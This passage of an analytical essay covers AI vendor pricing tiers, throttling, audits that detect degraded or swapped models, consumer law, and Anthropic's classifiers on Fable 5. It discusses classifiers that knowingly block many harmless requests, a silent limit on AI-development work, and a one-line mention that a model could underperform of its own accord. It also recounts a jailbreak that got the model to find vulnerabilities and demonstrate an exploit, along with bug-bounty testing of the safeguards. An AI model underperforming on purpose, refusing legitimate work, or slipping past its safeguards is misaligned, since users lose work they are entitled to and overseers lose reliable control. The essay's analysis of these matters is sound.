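Bergemann and colleagues also found an exception. A programmer and a novelist may want tokens for such different tasks that neither would take the other's plan. If the vendor can tie each plan to its tasks, it can charge each customer the full value of their plan and has no reason to hold anything back.

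Few real customers fit into two groups, because each has many tasks of different value. A single number can still describe each customer under one common formula for how tokens turn into quality. In the paper's numerical example, that number is *w* × √*s*, where *w* is the value of good work on a task and *s* is the share of tasks the customer needs done. A customer with a few valuable tasks (*w* = 1, *s* = 0.25) and one with many ordinary tasks (*w* = 0.5, *s* = 1) both score 0.5, so they choose the same package if the vendor can't control which tasks the tokens go to.

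In *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, the March 2026 revision of the paper, the vendor's best menu consists of contracts in which customers commit to spending a fixed amount. In return, they get a budget to divide among types of token, each priced at the vendor's cost. In the example above, a low buyer would pay $24 for $8 worth of computation and a high buyer $56 for $32 worth. Both could use the same model, but the low buyer would run out sooner or settle for less reasoning. The revision also covers vendors with several models and a leading vendor that faces open-source competitors. That competition changes how much computation customers get and which customers get any.

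### An incentive is not evidence of conduct

The vendor in the example gains by undersupplying its cheap plan, but that doesn't show that any real vendor does so. Suppose a second vendor's cost for the next unit of quality is 4 + *q*/2 dollars instead of *q*. Its efficient qualities are 4 and 8, the same ones the undersupplying vendor chose. A customer could measure both vendors' plans perfectly and still not know which vendor was holding back. The customer would also need to know the vendors' costs, which outsiders rarely see.

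The profit motive doesn't explain every limit. Anthropic, for example, charges the same price per token for Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5.

### When the vendor prefers to ration, or to sell more

A vendor's best menu depends on how its customers differ. In *Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services*, Zhong (2025) studies customers who differ in urgency, such as a reporter on deadline and an analyst who can wait until morning. The vendor can produce information only so fast, but within that limit it can design the service however it likes, even differently for each customer. Zhong proves that the vendor earns the most by giving everyone the design that a customer with unlimited access would choose, and selling different amounts of access to it. The reporter buys a small allowance, because a late answer is worthless to them, and the analyst buys a large one at a lower price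 per unit.

If each further delay hurts less than the one before, the same way of searching for an answer is best for every customer who wants it sooner. This remains true after the vendor allows for the discounts needed to keep customers on the right plans, so weakening the service for some of them would only lose revenue. In Zhong's numerical example, where an answer with no delay would be worth 1, the shared service with caps brings in about 0.2 per customer, while the better of two more familiar designs brings in about 0.12.

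This is a serious objection to the idea that vendors must weaken cheap tiers to protect expensive ones, and some of the plans on sale in late 2026 fit it. Google's two AI Ultra plans differ mainly in usage, as do the $100 and $200 ChatGPT plans. But Zhong's model doesn't explain why cheaper plans come with different AI models, which Zhong attributes to other causes, such as recovering training costs. It also assumes that serving a customer costs nothing and that a question has one definite answer. In an extension where partial answers have value, the best plan lets quality decline as the customer approaches the cap. Zhong suggests that a vendor could do this with versions of the model fine-tuned to give worse answers, which would be throttling by any definition.

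Advertising gives a vendor another way to separate its plans. In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) begin with a menu without ads, for customers whose taste for quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A customer at 0.75 gets quality 0.5, although 0.75 would be efficient, and everyone below 0.5 gets nothing. When the vendor can show ads, the revenue pays for some service for people who would have had none. Ads make answers on the middle plans less useful, and the vendor also lowers the quality of those plans. Premium customers see no ads and get the same service, but they pay more because the cheaper plans they could switch to are now worse.

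These results assume that better answers make ads more valuable, and Ji and colleagues have only indirect evidence for this. But OpenAI's first set of plans with ads involved a similar trade. Ji and colleagues report that in February 2026, free users could avoid ads by paying for a better plan or by accepting fewer messages a day.

When customers pay by the token, vendors have an incentive to use too much compute rather than throttle it. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a provider that can answer with 70 percent accuracy at a cost of 25 cents, or with 90 percent accuracy at a cost of $1. The provider charges 25 percent above cost, and the customer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. The cheaper answer leaves the customer about $1.09 better off and the more expensive one only 55 cents, but the provider earns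 about 6 cents on the first and 25 cents on the second. The provider picks the more expensive answer, and the customer stays because the only rival offers even less value. In experiments with open models, this overuse of compute made the market up to 19 percent less efficient.

A flat monthly fee gives the vendor a reason to limit usage, since each extra token costs money and brings in no revenue. Suspicions of throttling for profit therefore make more sense for subscriptions than for the API, where customers pay per token.

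### Speed as a version

FedEx may have held packages back to slow its cheaper service. AI vendors have less reason to add an artificial delay, because batching already makes slower answers cheaper to produce. McDougall and Sankaralingam built a pricing model on this tradeoff, with buyers who differ in how much they value an answer, how many tasks they have and how much they mind waiting. If faster hardware improves the service more for impatient buyers than for patient ones, the vendor can set prices at which each group picks the tier meant for it. This held in 83 percent of the 105 configurations they tested, using timings for two generations of Nvidia chips.

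Two tiers earned 26 to 66 percent more profit than the best single tier when hardware costs were a large share of a request's value. When requests were worth far more than their hardware cost and the faster chips were only modestly more expensive, every type of buyer did better on the fast tier, so the vendor needed only that tier.

Anthropic began selling faster responses separately on February 7, 2026 (Willison, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, fast mode made Claude Opus 4.6 answer 2.5 times as fast at the same quality. It cost $30 per million input tokens instead of $5. Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists a price of $10 for the later Opus 4.8. Opus 5, released in July, also costs $10 in fast mode, which Vercel's *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)* describes as the identical model with more computation allocated to it. eesel AI's *Claude Opus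 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) lists $5 for standard use and $2.50 for batch processing. Customers can therefore buy the same model at three prices, the highest four times the lowest.

The formula for batch costs, *c* × *L* / *B*, helps show how much of the fast price might be cost. If answers arrive 2.5 times as fast on the same chips, the vendor would have to cut the batch to a fifteenth of its usual size for the cost per request to rise sixfold, or to a fifth for it to double. Without knowing Anthropic's batch sizes, outsiders can't say how much of either price was profit. The fall from six times the standard price to twice could mean that fast service became cheaper to provide, or that Anthropic accepted a smaller margin.

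### Do the theory's assumptions hold for AI companies?

Versioning requires market power, which is weakened by open-weight models that anyone can download and run. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) describes a market in which many companies host the same open models, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 performed broadly as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at about a twentieth of the price. Chinese vendors then set their API prices with DeepSeek's in mind, even for customers who never switched.

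Customers still buy expensive models despite cheap alternatives. *State of AI* (2026) examines usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many vendors, and finds only a weak relationship between a model's price and its use. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates from OpenRouter data that open models gained market share after R1, while use of closed models also grew. As *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out, OpenRouter attracts developers who want to be able to switch, and leaves out the vendors' own consumer apps. If vendors have some pricing power even there, they probably have more over people who subscribe to a chat app. But the price data are weaker evidence than they look, because better models tend to cost more, so a weak link between price and use doesn't show how many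 customers a vendor would lose by raising its own price.

Open models can limit undersupply without removing it. In the earlier example with two kinds of buyer, if any host can supply quality up to 5 at cost, a low buyer can get quality 5 for $12.50 and come out $17.50 ahead. The vendor can then no longer sell them quality 4 at a profit. It won't offer them quality 6 either, because that would earn at most 50 cents from each low buyer and require another $2 discount for each high buyer. Low buyers end up with quality 5, the same as the best open model, and the vendor's average profit falls from $20 to $2.25.

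Apart from pricing motives, a vendor with market power may hold back service to win users from competing apps. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a vendor that sells API access to companies whose apps compete with its own. Giving them slower or weaker service wins over some of their users but drives some of the companies away from the API. The vendor gains if the new users bring in more than the lost API sales. Weakening service is less profitable when the companies can easily change suppliers. Besanson's example is coding tools, where Anthropic's Claude Code competes with products built on Anthropic's API. The paper also compares the risk across individual companies, using ratings that rest partly on judgment.

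### Who suffers from a weak tier

A damaged good, which a vendor degrades without saving money, is profitable only if it meets McAfee's condition that the damage lowers the product's value proportionally more for keen buyers than for others. When higher quality costs more to provide, as in the two-plan example, it's enough that keen buyers would pay more dollars for an improvement than other buyers would.

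Heavy users may be less willing to pay than light users. *Second-degree Price Discrimination* (Ghili, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) cites research on news subscriptions in which people willing to pay less read more, with a correlation of about −0.72. AI could be similar. A student might ask a chatbot fifty questions a day and struggle to afford $20 a month, while a lawyer might ask three a week and be happy to pay $200. A message cap would push the student to upgrade and leave the lawyer on the cheap plan. Lowering reasoning effort on the cheap plan would probably separate them better, if the lawyer's questions are the harder ones.

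A vendor can test whether to sell a weaker, cheaper version with an experiment that Ghili and colleagues designed and ran with an airline. The vendor cuts the price of both versions by the same amount and tracks which one new customers choose. If they mostly choose the cheaper version, people with less to spend also care less about the upgrade, and selling two versions is likely to be profitable. If they favour the better version, a weak tier will do a poor job of separating customers by how much they are willing to pay.

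### Sharing accounts

The menu can also fail if customers can share or resell what they buy. In the two-plan example, the top plan includes $32 worth of computation for $56, and the cheap plan includes $8 worth for $24. Four low buyers who split a top plan would each get $8 worth of computation for $14 instead of $24. The vendor therefore has to tie each plan to one person or make sharing inconvenient.

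Pooling accounts gets around a usage limit more easily than a quality limit. Two accounts give a customer twice as many messages, but two low-effort answers together usually aren't as good as one high-effort answer. A customer can partly make up for the lower quality by asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer, which improves accuracy on some tasks but quickly uses up the message allowance.

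### Reputation and secrecy

Versioning works only if customers know the cheap plan is worse, because they won't pay to avoid a weakness they haven't noticed. A vendor that weakens a tier to sell upgrades therefore has a reason to say so on its price list. Weakening a tier secretly makes more sense as a way to save money on customers who have already paid.

A vendor could hold back a cheaper tier without buyers easily noticing. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) compares AI services to credence goods, the economists' term for services that buyers can't easily evaluate, such as car repairs. Sellers of such services have an incentive to change what they provide or what they bill for. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* found that even among companies hosting the same open model, price gave some indication of speed but not of how well a host would handle a particular kind of task. It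 also found that hosts' performance on such tasks changed over time.

A vendor that secretly cuts quality risks being caught, because users can notice a changed default setting, as those who complained about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 did. An openly weak tier can also hurt the vendor's reputation. Future subscribers often try the free plan first, and if it's poor enough, they may conclude that the company's models are poor.

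### Cheaper computation

The cost of quality drives undersupply in the two-plan example, but cheaper computation can widen the shortfall before eliminating it. Suppose that no available model can provide more than quality 8. At the original cost, low buyers get 4 where 6 would be efficient. If costs fall by a quarter, they get 5.3 where 8 would be efficient, so the shortfall grows. If costs halve, the vendor gives them 8, the same as everyone else, and sells a single plan. Ji and colleagues find that plans can merge in a similar way when advertising pays for upgrades until every plan reaches the best available quality.

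However, the best available quality keeps improving. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that token prices halved about every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Flagship models showed no clear trend, because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others. If the best model keeps improving as fast as costs fall, the vendor in the example never switches to selling one plan. Low buyers' plan would improve every year but still offer two-thirds of the quality that would be efficient for them.

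## Telling deliberate throttling from cost cutting, scarcity and faults

A customer who notices that an AI product has become worse usually can't tell why. The vendor may have introduced a fault, run short of chips, cut its costs or held the product back to sell upgrades. To narrow down the cause, it helps to ask whether the vendor chose the change, whether undoing it would cost the vendor anything, whether it differs by tier, and whether the vendor told users.

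### What the answers mean

A change that nobody at the vendor chose is a fault. But throttling depends on what the vendor knows, so a fault becomes throttling if the vendor discovers it and leaves it in place to save money.

If undoing the change would take more computing, the vendor may have wanted to save money or had no chips to spare. Scarcity is more plausible when the service also has outages and the vendor restores quality as new capacity arrives. If undoing the change would take no extra computing, the vendor needs another reason, such as selling upgrades or preventing misuse (as with the silent limits on AI development work in Fable 5).

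A restriction that applies only to cheap plans is consistent with both versioning and scarcity, because a vendor with too few chips also has a reason to serve its best-paying customers first. A restriction on every plan is poor evidence of versioning, since it gives nobody a reason to upgrade.

An undisclosed reduction in capability suggests cost saving or a fault, because selling better and worse versions of a product works only if customers know which plan is worse. Disclosure also varies, from a notice on the screen to a line in a help page.

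The table applies the questions to six episodes from 2025 and 2026.

| Episode | Chosen? | Costly to undo? | Differs by tier? | Users told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude bugs, August and September 2025 | No | Only the repair work | No sign of it | After complaints |
| Claude Code's default effort lowered, March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Some Pro users couldn't change it | Yes, in the product |
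| Claude Code loses its reasoning, March 26 to April 10, 2026 | No | No, it probably saved money | No sign of it | After the repair |
| Claude Code told to be brief, April 16 to 20, 2026 | Yes, but apparently not the harm | Slightly | No sign of it | After the repair |
| Fable 5 leaves the Pro plan, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In advance |
| ChatGPT switches to a smaller model after 160 messages | Yes | Yes | Affected Go and Plus | In a help page |

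### Claude's faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping faults, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A routing error affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31. Misconfigured servers corrupted the output of three models for four to nine days. A bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for chips, disrupted Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

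Users had some reason to suspect rationing, because Anthropic's head of reliability, Todd Underwood, acknowledged that the company had also had capacity problems through much of July and August. Anthropic said it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". In a status notice quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), the company also denied any intentional degradation and dated one of the Sonnet 4 bugs from August 5 to September 4.

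Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account directly, but the symptoms fit it. Corrupted output takes about as much computing as correct output, so Anthropic had little to gain from producing it. The damage also depended on the model and hardware handling a request, which would be an odd pattern if the company were trying to sell upgrades.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the next wave of complaints to three separate changes to its coding tool, two of which worked as designed.

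On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. High effort sometimes made the model think so long that the program appeared frozen, and it used up customers' allowances faster. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results much more quickly on most tasks. The company explained the change in a dialog box and later added notices at startup, but most users kept the new default. Anthropic restored high effort on April 7 and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

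This was throttling because Anthropic knowingly served a weaker configuration by default, even though Claude Code users could undo it in a menu. But *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Pro subscribers could not change the setting in the desktop app or in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the company would test high effort as the default for Teams and Enterprise customers, which would have made effort differ by tier.

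Anthropic told Axios that neither a shortage of computing power nor its new Mythos model was behind the change. But subscribers pay a flat fee, so lowering effort saved the company computing power whatever its reason. Later in April, Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). It had also just tested removing Claude Code from the Pro plan for about 2 percent of new sign-ups. Lower effort speeds up answers, makes allowances last longer and cuts costs, so the effects don't reveal which of these Anthropic cared about most.

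On March 26, Anthropic set Claude Code to delete the model's old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The system has to reprocess the whole conversation at that point, and deleting some of it makes this cheaper. A bug made the program keep deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude continued working without its record of why it had made earlier choices. The bug also forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have cached, which Anthropic believes used up users' allowances faster. Anthropic was therefore probably paying more to deliver worse answers, which is good evidence of a fault.

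The intended deletion was still a way to save computing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic wanted to make idle sessions cheaper and used speed as an excuse. Anthropic mentions both speed and lower cost in its account, but describes the saving as the user's.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more, and to keep text between actions under 25 words. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests then showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. If the company didn't know the instruction made Claude worse at coding, the change wasn't throttling, even though it was deliberate.

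Anthropic also says in its account that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is defensible if "models" means the weights, which none of the three changes altered. But customers could easily read it as a promise about the product, and that would be false, because Anthropic chose a default that it had found slightly less intelligent in its own tests.

### What users measured

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the model reads files, edits them or runs other software. Claude had started reading less code before editing it, and she linked this to shallower reasoning. Cherny replied that she had partly mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning, because Anthropic had stopped displaying all of it. That change could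 explain a fall in visible reasoning, but not why Claude read fewer files.

In Laurenzo's data, the shift begins in late February, before Anthropic lowered the default effort. One possible cause is adaptive thinking, introduced in early February, which lets the model adjust how much it reasons. Cherny examined five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all run at high effort. He reported on the forum Hacker News, posting as bcherny, that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. Anthropic didn't include this problem among the three causes in its published account.

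Other figures from that spring are harder to interpret. The security firm TrustedSec measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code, while Anthropic found a 3 percent drop from the brevity instruction, but the two numbers measure different things. Another firm, Veracode, found that Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of coding tasks, almost the same rate as the older Opus 4.1 (51 percent) and Sonnet 4.5 (50 percent), though Nolan cites the result as a sign of decline. Some users may also have become used to Claude and begun to notice flaws that had always been there.

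### Fable 5 and scarce capacity

Anthropic blamed limited capacity for its plan to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions. According to Tech2, the company said demand had been hard to predict, so it was introducing the model in stages while it secured more computing power. Anthropic postponed the removal twice, first to July 7, as Noqta reports. This is consistent with the company being unsure how much it could supply.

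However, these subscribers could keep using Fable 5 by buying credits at the API price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, as Android Authority explains. Charging by use is a sensible way to ration a scarce model and also a way to earn more from it.

Months later, Pro subscribers still pay by use for Fable 5, and for the newer 5.1 and 5.2 as well, according to Anthropic. Capacity may still be short, but the longer this arrangement lasts across new models, the more it looks like ordinary versioning, with the best models reserved for the expensive plans.

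### OpenAI and Google

A chip shortage can also cause errors instead of weaker answers. On February 10, 2026, OpenAI had too few servers for GPT-5.2, and paying ChatGPT users got more errors than usual for about 105 minutes. These errors were easy to distinguish from a product being held back to sell upgrades.

Vaughan (2026), a software developer, writes in *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* that Go and Plus subscribers could send GPT-5.5 160 messages every three hours before ChatGPT moved them to a smaller model. OpenAI's help pages mentioned the switch, but according to Vaughan the app gave no notice of it and continued to display the name GPT-5.5. If he is right, the silent switch is better explained as a way to save money than as a way to sell upgrades.

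OpenAI also investigated complaints that Codex had become worse. Tibo (2025) reported the Codex team's findings on October 31 in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*. The team found no single large cause and blamed several small faults and gradual changes in behaviour, some of them from new features. In January 2026, the outside developer johnzfitch reported another fault in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. It was in a version that OpenAI had released on October 1, 2025, before the investigation. A vendor can search in good faith and still miss a fault, so its failure to find a cause doesn't show that users imagined the decline.

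Model updates can also change how a product behaves, without any fault or decision to save money. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that Google offers developers names for its Gemini models that automatically point to the latest stable version. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. The model behind such a name can change without the developer expecting it, and the new one may be worse at the task the developer cares about even if it is better at most others.

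### How many trials a benchmark needs

The obvious way to check for a decline is to run the same test before and after. Small declines take a surprising number of trials to detect. Suppose a model used to solve a share *p*₁ of tasks and now solves *p*₂. The number of trials needed in each period is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when nothing has changed (5 percent significance), and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of catching a real change (80 percent power). For a fall from 70 to 65 percent, the formula gives

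7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,370 trials before the change and 1,370 after it.

Somebody who runs 50 tasks a day would need about four weeks of results from before the change and another four from after it. Detecting a fall from 70 to 67 percent, which is one way to read the 3 percent drop from Anthropic's brevity instruction, would take more than 3,700 trials in each period. The instruction was in place for four days. Using the same tasks in both periods reduces the number of trials needed, because differences in difficulty between tasks then matter less, but a few dozen are still far too few.

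Results shared online are also skewed toward apparent declines. If a thousand people each run a two-sided test on an unchanged model at 5 percent significance, about 25 will find a statistically significant fall by chance, and they are the most likely to post their results.

Small samples can mislead researchers. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on four dates about two weeks apart and found that its accuracy at low effort ranged from 71 to 87 percent. They concluded that the service varies over time. But their audits of this model used only 28 to 38 pairs of requests, so much of that range could be due to chance.

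### Detecting a substituted model

An auditor can detect that a model has changed without measuring its quality, by comparing the service's output with text from a trusted copy of the advertised model or with the service's own earlier output. This comparison also helps catch resellers and hosting companies that substitute a cheaper model for the one they advertise.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several such methods in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found that quantized models, whose weights the provider has rounded to fewer digits, were hard to detect. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than chance at telling quantized models from the originals. Benchmarks hardly helped either, since the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 78.2 percent on a general knowledge test and its quantized version scored 77.8 percent.

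Cai and colleagues also tried a statistical test that takes many answers from two sources and measures how often the tokens match within each source and between them. It could detect some quantized models when a provider used them for every request, but it did no better than chance when the provider used one for only a fifth of requests. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses mixed traffic with a method for estimating what share of requests a reseller sends to a different model.

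A model's token probabilities reveal more about changes to the model than its text does. Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could choose, and some APIs report the highest ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a service the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and check whether the average probabilities have changed. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of further training. Checking a service every hour costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for a test that compares text.

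The researchers monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models and none involved the 19 OpenAI services they monitored. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

Only 23 percent of the services reachable on OpenRouter reported token probabilities, and Anthropic's API did not when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes without these probabilities by finding inputs for which a model's two most likely next tokens are almost tied. With randomness set to its minimum, even a tiny change to the model can change which token it picks, and so visibly change its reply. They tried this on 131 services and found suitable inputs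 for most of them, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only methods.

An auditor also has to monitor the right product. Anthropic says the Claude Code changes of spring 2026 didn't affect its API, so even a perfect monitor of the API would have missed them.

Checking reasoning effort requires a different approach, because the model stays the same. Zhang and colleagues send a reseller each question twice in random order, once at the effort the customer has paid for and once at a lower effort. If the reseller cheats by treating both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and repeatedly bets part of it on the answer to the higher-effort request. These bets are fair if the reseller is cheating, so the dollar has at most a 5 percent chance of ever growing to $20. The reseller passes if the dollar reaches $20,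 and seven straight wins are enough to get there.

Six of the seven audited resellers failed at least one audit. Together they failed 20 of 89, and in 11 of those the reseller appeared to be supplying more reasoning than the customer had requested, which is profitable if it charges by the token. The method can miss some throttling, since a reseller that reduced maximum effort to medium might still pass if medium beat low. It also couldn't audit seven of the 27 models, including GPT-6 Astra, which did as well at low effort as at high on the test questions.

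### Why a difference doesn't reveal a motive

None of these methods can show why a service changed. In one change that Chauvin and colleagues detected, the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in how the system splits text. Zhang and colleagues' method can't distinguish reduced effort from a weaker model, and a bug that discarded the model's reasoning might produce the same results. A model could also underperform of its own accord.

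An auditor could rule out some explanations by testing a cheap plan and an expensive one at the same time, as McAfee did with FedEx, and giving both the same tasks at busy and quiet hours. If only the cheap plan became worse, and only at busy hours, rationing would be the most likely explanation. If the cheap plan were worse at all hours, the auditor would still need to know the vendor's costs to tell cost cutting from versioning. Internal documents would be better evidence of motive than any test.

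Vendors' terms can discourage such experiments. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine AI developers either prohibit benchmarking or restrict competitive uses in ways that could cover it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a clause, and according to press reports, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns.

### What consumer law says

A vendor can break US consumer law without intending to deceive anyone. The Federal Trade Commission treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. In 2014 it sued the phone company AT&T for selling "unlimited" data plans and then drastically slowing the data of customers who used more than a certain amount in a month. AT&T settled for $60 million in 2019 and agreed to disclose such limits prominently. By that standard, disclosing a switch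 to a smaller model on a help page might not be enough if the app still displays the larger model's name.

France's consumer authority fined Apple €25 million in 2020 for failing to tell iPhone owners that software updates could slow down phones with old batteries. Apple said it had slowed the phones to stop them from shutting down unexpectedly, but that didn't excuse its failure to tell owners.

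The European Union's directive on digital content and services (2019/770) sets conditions for changing a service during a contract. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, the customer must pay nothing extra, and the vendor must explain the change clearly. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse, the vendor must give reasonable notice and the customer can cancel within 30 days. Customers lose the right to cancel if they can keep the unchanged version at no extra cost. A menu that restores high effort might meet that exception, which would give Claude Code users a weaker complaint than Cowork users who had no such menu. The directive protects only consumers, and many people who complained about Claude Code were using it for work.

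The EU also regulates AI models directly, but Abraham and Bucknall argue that its rules don't say clearly when a change after release requires disclosure or a new evaluation. The rules apply mainly to the model, although vendors often change the system around it. Abraham and Bucknall propose that vendors disclose every change to system prompts, classifiers, routing and the amount of computation allowed per answer. Under that proposal, Anthropic would have had to report both the lower default effort and the brevity instruction, even if it thought they were harmless.

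## Limits imposed for safety and whether they may be hidden

Outsiders usually have to guess why a vendor has limited a product. But Anthropic published the limits on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it released on June 9, 2026, along with its reasons for them. It presented the limits as safety measures. One of them would have weakened some answers without telling the users who received them, and Anthropic dropped the secrecy within two days.

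### One model, two products, one price

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 belong to what Anthropic calls the Mythos class, a level above Opus, its previous top line. In April 2026 the company gave the first Mythos-class model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software. This programme, Project Glasswing, let them look for and fix vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic said then that it hoped to offer such models to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards.

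Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model that share the same weights. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity classifiers removed. Anthropic reported that the two performed effectively the same in sessions where no classifier intervened.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. This is good evidence that Anthropic wasn't using Fable 5 to protect sales of a more expensive version, as IBM did with its slowed-down printer. Ordinary Fable 5 customers couldn't buy Mythos 5, and the partners who could paid nothing extra. Anthropic could probably have charged them more, since Mythos Preview had cost over twice as much and the company expected Mythos 5 to be at least comparable to it in most cases.

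Anthropic still rationed access, by vetting customers instead of charging more. Passing the vetting can be worth a lot to a customer. A security company in Glasswing got the stronger model at the standard rate, while a competitor outside it couldn't get access by offering to pay more. The partners included Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Equal prices therefore rule out versioning, but they don't rule out every commercial motive for choosing who gets access.

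### What the classifiers did

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for signs of distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train another model. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead.

In Claude's apps, the switch to Opus 4.8 happened automatically, and a notice named the model that had answered. According to Anthropic, the API by default blocked the request and returned a reason with a category. Developers could program their own software to try another model, or opt in to an automatic fallback that the response would record.

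Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5 percent of sessions is an average over all users, so it is a poor guide to any one user's experience. A chemist would have triggered the classifiers constantly, because Fable 5 passed on most questions about chemistry and biology, while somebody writing contracts might never have triggered one.

Anthropic made the safeguards this broad because much advanced work in these fields is dual use: the same answer can help a defender or an attacker. In biology, its earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to weapons, and the company was no longer sure this was enough. In one exercise, it asked teams of biologists to use the new model to design a defence for crops against an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams of generalists outperformed all three teams that included specialists. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold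 for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

The cybersecurity classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive tasks, but nobody was trying to evade them in that test. Participants in an outside bug bounty did try, and found no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour) in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief initial test.

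### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

A safety classifier can block harmless requests or allow harmful ones, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

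A wide safety margin can block many harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 100 out of a million cybersecurity requests are harmful. A classifier with a narrow margin catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the harmless requests, or about 5,000. With a wide margin, it catches 99 and wrongly flags 2 percent, or about 20,000. The wide margin therefore stops nine more harmful requests but blocks about 15,000 more harmless ones. That may be worth it if one of the nine could have shut down a hospital, but nearly everyone whose request is blocked will have a legitimate complaint.

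The margin also makes some jailbreaks less serious. A user who gets slightly past the classifier may only get answers to requests that Anthropic blocked out of caution. Soon after launch, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that Anthropic put in this category. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and other weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

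The US government reacted more strongly, placing export controls on both models on June 12 that barred Anthropic from serving foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both products for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which made the product somewhat worse for ordinary programmers, although Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed nothing that cheaper models couldn't do.

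Users could at least see all of this happening. They knew when a classifier had flagged their request, and which model had replied.

### The silent limit on AI development

Anthropic's launch post listed the areas the classifiers covered and promised to tell users whenever a fallback occurred. The 319-page system card added another restriction on page 13. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced.

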